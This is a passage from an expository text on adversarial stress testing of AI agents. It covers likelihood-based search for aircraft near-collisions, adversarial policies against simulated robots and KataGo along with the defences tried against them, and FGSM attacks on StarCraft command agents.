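With two aircraft, Lee and colleagues ran 100 searches from different starting positions, each with 2,000 simulated encounters of up to 50 seconds. Eighteen of the searches found a near-collision. With three aircraft and 1,000 simulations per search, 25 of 100 did. Ordinary random simulation found none in two-aircraft encounters when given the same computing time as the tree search.

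The 18% comes from searches designed to find near-collisions, so it isn't an accident rate. In one case, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so an instruction to climb sent the lower aircraft up towards the other. Most of the near-collisions had several causes like this, and Lee and colleagues judged many of them very unlikely in real operations.

The most useful discovery was a fault in encounters between three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, telling one to climb and the other to descend. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages normally holds level while the others go around it, but in some encounters all three received conflicting messages and none got out of the way. The search found this fault without any knowledge of how the coordination worked. The developers already knew about it and were working on it.

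### Likelihood in place of distance

An image attack limits the L2 or L-infinity distance to keep the change unnoticeable, but two ordinary aircraft encounters can be far apart on either measure. A tester wants to know how often a disturbance happens, and the simulator already includes a model of that for drawing random flights.

Likelihood is closer to the older measure than it looks. If a disturbance follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ around an average of zero, then

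ln p(x) = constant − ½(x/σ)².

Maximising the likelihood of a fixed number of such disturbances means minimising their squared L2 distance, with each quantity measured in its own standard deviations. A turn of three standard deviations in one second adds 4.5 to the negative log-likelihood, ignoring constants, while a turn of one standard deviation in each of three seconds adds 1.5 in total. The negative log-likelihood also covers discrete events, so a pilot's decision that happens one time in a hundred adds 4.6. In the driving example at the start, a probability model would score an extra metre of gap and a change of traffic light by how often each happens.

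The estimated likelihood of an encounter is only as accurate as the model. ACAS X warns pilots about nearby traffic well before it tells them to manoeuvre, but the simulator leaves out the effect of those warnings. Lee and colleagues therefore believe that sudden dives towards another aircraft are even rarer than their model predicts. They also doubt that aircraft could generally get into the starting position of one near-collision. The search chooses only what happens after the start, so legal actions guarantee a reachable encounter only if the starting position is reachable.

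A likely failure can also be unavoidable. In one three-aircraft encounter, an aircraft had traffic closing in from above and more below, and Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether any instruction would have prevented the failure. A second method, differential stress testing, partly addresses this problem by running ACAS X and the older system, TCAS, on the same seeds and rewarding encounters in which only one of them fails. From 2,700 starting positions, it found 28 near-collisions that only ACAS X suffered and 39 that only TCAS suffered. It is probably fairer to compare the number of starting positions that led to these failures, 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS, because one start can yield several similar failures.

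If the aircraft survive an encounter with TCAS, there seems to have been a way to escape it. This isn't quite proof, because the same seed can produce different disturbances in each simulation once the two systems give different instructions.

The later paper *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) kept the reward but replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns which disturbances to choose. It reports finding more likely failures with less computation. ScenePilot also trains its attacking car by reinforcement learning, but with a physical score instead of a likelihood. Falsification looks for the most severe violation of a rule rather than the most likely one.

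### Opponents that win by lying down

In a contest between two agents, the adversary can be the other player. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots that had learned to kick penalties, wrestle, or run past a blocker. Each robot followed a policy, a rule that turns what an agent observes into an action. The victims had learned their policies through self-play, training against older versions of their opponents, so they had practised against many competent players.

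The attackers could play against a frozen victim as often as they liked, but could not see its weights or gradient. Freezing the victim turns the game into a Markov decision process for one player, because the victim becomes part of the environment. Gleave and colleagues trained a new opponent by reinforcement learning and rewarded it only for winning. They used gradients of the adversary's own network, estimated from the results of games. Training took 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victim.

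In the blocking game, an ordinary opponent stopped the runner in 47% of games, while the adversary stopped it in 86% without standing up. The adversary fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell too, usually without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the adversary's position from the runner, feeding it a fixed, typical starting position instead. The blinded runner won 99% of games against the same adversary but did worse against the ordinary opponent, which now won 78%. So the adversary had been winning by influencing what the runner saw, and each observation came from a body position that was possible for the simulated robot. The test also shows that the runner's losses were avoidable, since the same runner could beat the adversary by ignoring it.

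Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the blocking games, so strange behaviour alone wasn't enough to win. The attack was weaker in sumo, where an agent that falls loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring, which beat one victim in 88% of games but did worse than ordinary opponents against the other two.

The adversary won much less often when four-legged "ants" replaced the humanoid wrestlers. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary controlling fewer values in the victim's input, 15 instead of 24. That would fit with FGSM, whose effect grows with the number of inputs, but ants are also harder to knock over. Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that policies remain vulnerable even when the agent sees the full state in only a few numbers.

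Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%. A runner trained only against the adversary could no longer play well against the ordinary opponent, and one trained against both lost to the ordinary opponent in 57% of games instead of 48%. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runners, and the new adversaries won at least as often as the first. But the new adversaries had to trip the runner physically, so the training may have blocked the first adversary's easier method.

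### Beating a superhuman Go program

Simulated wrestlers aren't very good at wrestling, and a stronger player might not have the same weaknesses. KataGo was the strongest public program for Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. It combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search and plays far better than any human. The attack in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights or compute its gradient.

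The adversaries trained by playing against frozen copies of KataGo. In a normal tree search, a program predicts its opponent's moves the same way it chooses its own. The adversary's search instead uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. Training began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones, because an adversary that loses every game learns slowly.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass while some of the adversary's stones still stood in KataGo's territory. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and KataGo got no points for that territory under the scoring rules for computer Go. The win relied on a scoring technicality, but KataGo had trained under those rules. A ban on passing early stopped the attack, and the adversary lost all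 1,000 games.

Training a new adversary against the patched program produced a much more serious attack. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before. Training this adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

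The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Go players therefore can't be ranked on a single scale of skill, and KataGo's results against ordinary opponents are weak evidence of how badly it can play. Self-play may help to hide the fault, because a program that never sets such traps gets no practice at escaping them. People had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier exploitation of either weakness.

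The weakness also extends beyond one network, though the adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained on. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. A person could not do the same with an image attack made of thousands of tiny pixel changes.

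### Three defences for KataGo

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games, 0.08% at first, from positions with these rings. The original adversary won none of 50 games against one of the retrained networks, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later networks and two other defences. The table gives the adversary's win rate, with KataGo's search measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines per move. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

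| KataGo version | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022, no defence | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on rings | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more such training | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, more again | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
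| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |

More search makes the attack harder but doesn't stop it. The 72% figure comes from only 50 games, but at that setting KataGo would need over an hour per move on good home hardware.

The "gift" adversary exploits a different fault. KataGo gives away two stones to set up capturing one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule.

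In the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained an adversary to beat KataGo and KataGo to beat the adversary. The final version lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. The separately trained adversary in the last row beat it using less than 5% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversaries' winning shapes differ slightly in size and in the stones inside the ring. Humans find them all about equally easy to handle, but KataGo seems to learn each variation without learning the general pattern.

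For their third defence, Tseng and colleagues changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and they wondered whether this made a large ring hard to recognise. They trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, to play at a professional level, but ring attacks beat it as well.

The defences did make new attacks harder, particularly when KataGo searched deeply, and much more training of this kind might make attacks require too much computation. But Tseng and colleagues point out that robustness should be easy to achieve in Go, because it has superhuman players, few legal moves and no in-game penalty for being careful.

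### FGSM on a simulated battlefield

*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, 2023) takes the opposite approach and edits what the agent sees. Dabholkar and colleagues trained agents to command a "Blue" force in StarCraft II, a strategy game that US Army researchers had adapted to resemble real units and terrain. In one scenario Blue attacks across a dry riverbed, and in the other it defends a base.

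The agent receives a map image of 256 by 256 pixels and a list of 287 numbers, including unit types, positions, health and scores. The attacker has the network's weights and applies FGSM to both before the agent sees them. FGSM needs a correct answer to move the network's output away from, but no action in a battle is labelled correct, so the attacker uses the agent's most probable action instead.

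In most tests, the median reward dropped steeply even at ε = 0.05. At ε = 0.1, Blue's troops headed for empty parts of the map or moved back and forth in place. In the riverbed scenario, the aircraft that Blue relies on to win finished with an average of 2% of their health.

The altered observations very likely don't correspond to possible states of the battle, though Dabholkar and colleagues don't test this. FGSM shifts nearly every pixel by the same amount, which puts a haze over a map that the game draws cleanly. It shifts the values in the list the same way, even though a unit's type is a category and its health has to agree with what happened a moment earlier. The map and the list also describe the same units, and nothing in the attack keeps them consistent. Wang and colleagues make a related objection to an attack that adds two stones to KataGo's board, because the altered history implies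 that KataGo had just chosen a poor move.

How much this matters depends on the attacker. Dabholkar and colleagues assume an intruder has taken over the sensors, and such an intruder can send impossible data. The data would still have to pass any checks in the receiving software, but the study considers only whether a person would notice the noise on the map. An enemy commander who can only move troops could not produce these observations.

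The damage also came mostly from the map image. For small changes, altering the image alone did about as much harm as altering both inputs, while altering the 287 numbers alone did little. The image contains 228 times as many values and shows the terrain and troop positions. The result is therefore better evidence that FGSM works on images in a military simulation than that it works on a structured description of a battle.

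The attack largely failed against one agent that had learned the riverbed scenario poorly and against a partly trained agent that used a different learning algorithm. Dabholkar and colleagues sampled 10,000 random points around one observation and found that both networks' outputs barely changed. They suggest that poorly trained agents may be more robust. But random sampling is a weak search, and they had chosen FGSM over PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack to save computation. The attack may equally have failed because the loss was too flat to give FGSM a direction to follow. Both agents also earned low rewards before the attack, so it had less reward to remove.

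### What a learned adversary costs

FGSM needs one gradient per observation. The search for a single aircraft encounter took 2,000 simulations, and the adversary in the blocking game took about eight hours on four processor cores. The ring attack on KataGo would have taken six years on one graphics card. Some of this computation produces a trained policy that can play any number of games, while FGSM must be run again for each input.

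Learned adversaries also tend to settle on one attack, because a reward for winning includes nothing extra for finding a second way to win. This is why the ring attack appeared only after the ban on early passing. Tseng and colleagues got the gift attack by starting from an early, less specialised version of the adversary.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) builds variety into the search. Its method for simulated football, MADRID, divides the pitch into 160 cells and keeps a separate collection of difficult situations for each cell the ball can be in, much as MAP-Elites did for traffic. MADRID alters a stored situation and keeps the new version if it increases the tested team's regret, which is how far the team falls short of what a reference policy achieves from the same start. An unwinnable situation produces little regret because the reference policy fails in it too.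 However, MADRID edits the starting situation, so unlike the Go adversaries, it doesn't guarantee that the situation could arise in play.

If a learned adversary wins 72% of games, the best possible opponent must win at least that often, but an adversary's loss doesn't show that a better one would also lose. Lee and colleagues make a similar point about the 82 two-aircraft searches that found no near-collision, where either none was reachable or the search missed it. In the nine-round Go contest, the adversaries trained in rounds five, six and eight did rather badly against the versions of KataGo they were meant to beat, and a tester who had stopped there might have declared the defence a success. The ninth adversary, which trained for longer, beat all three versions.
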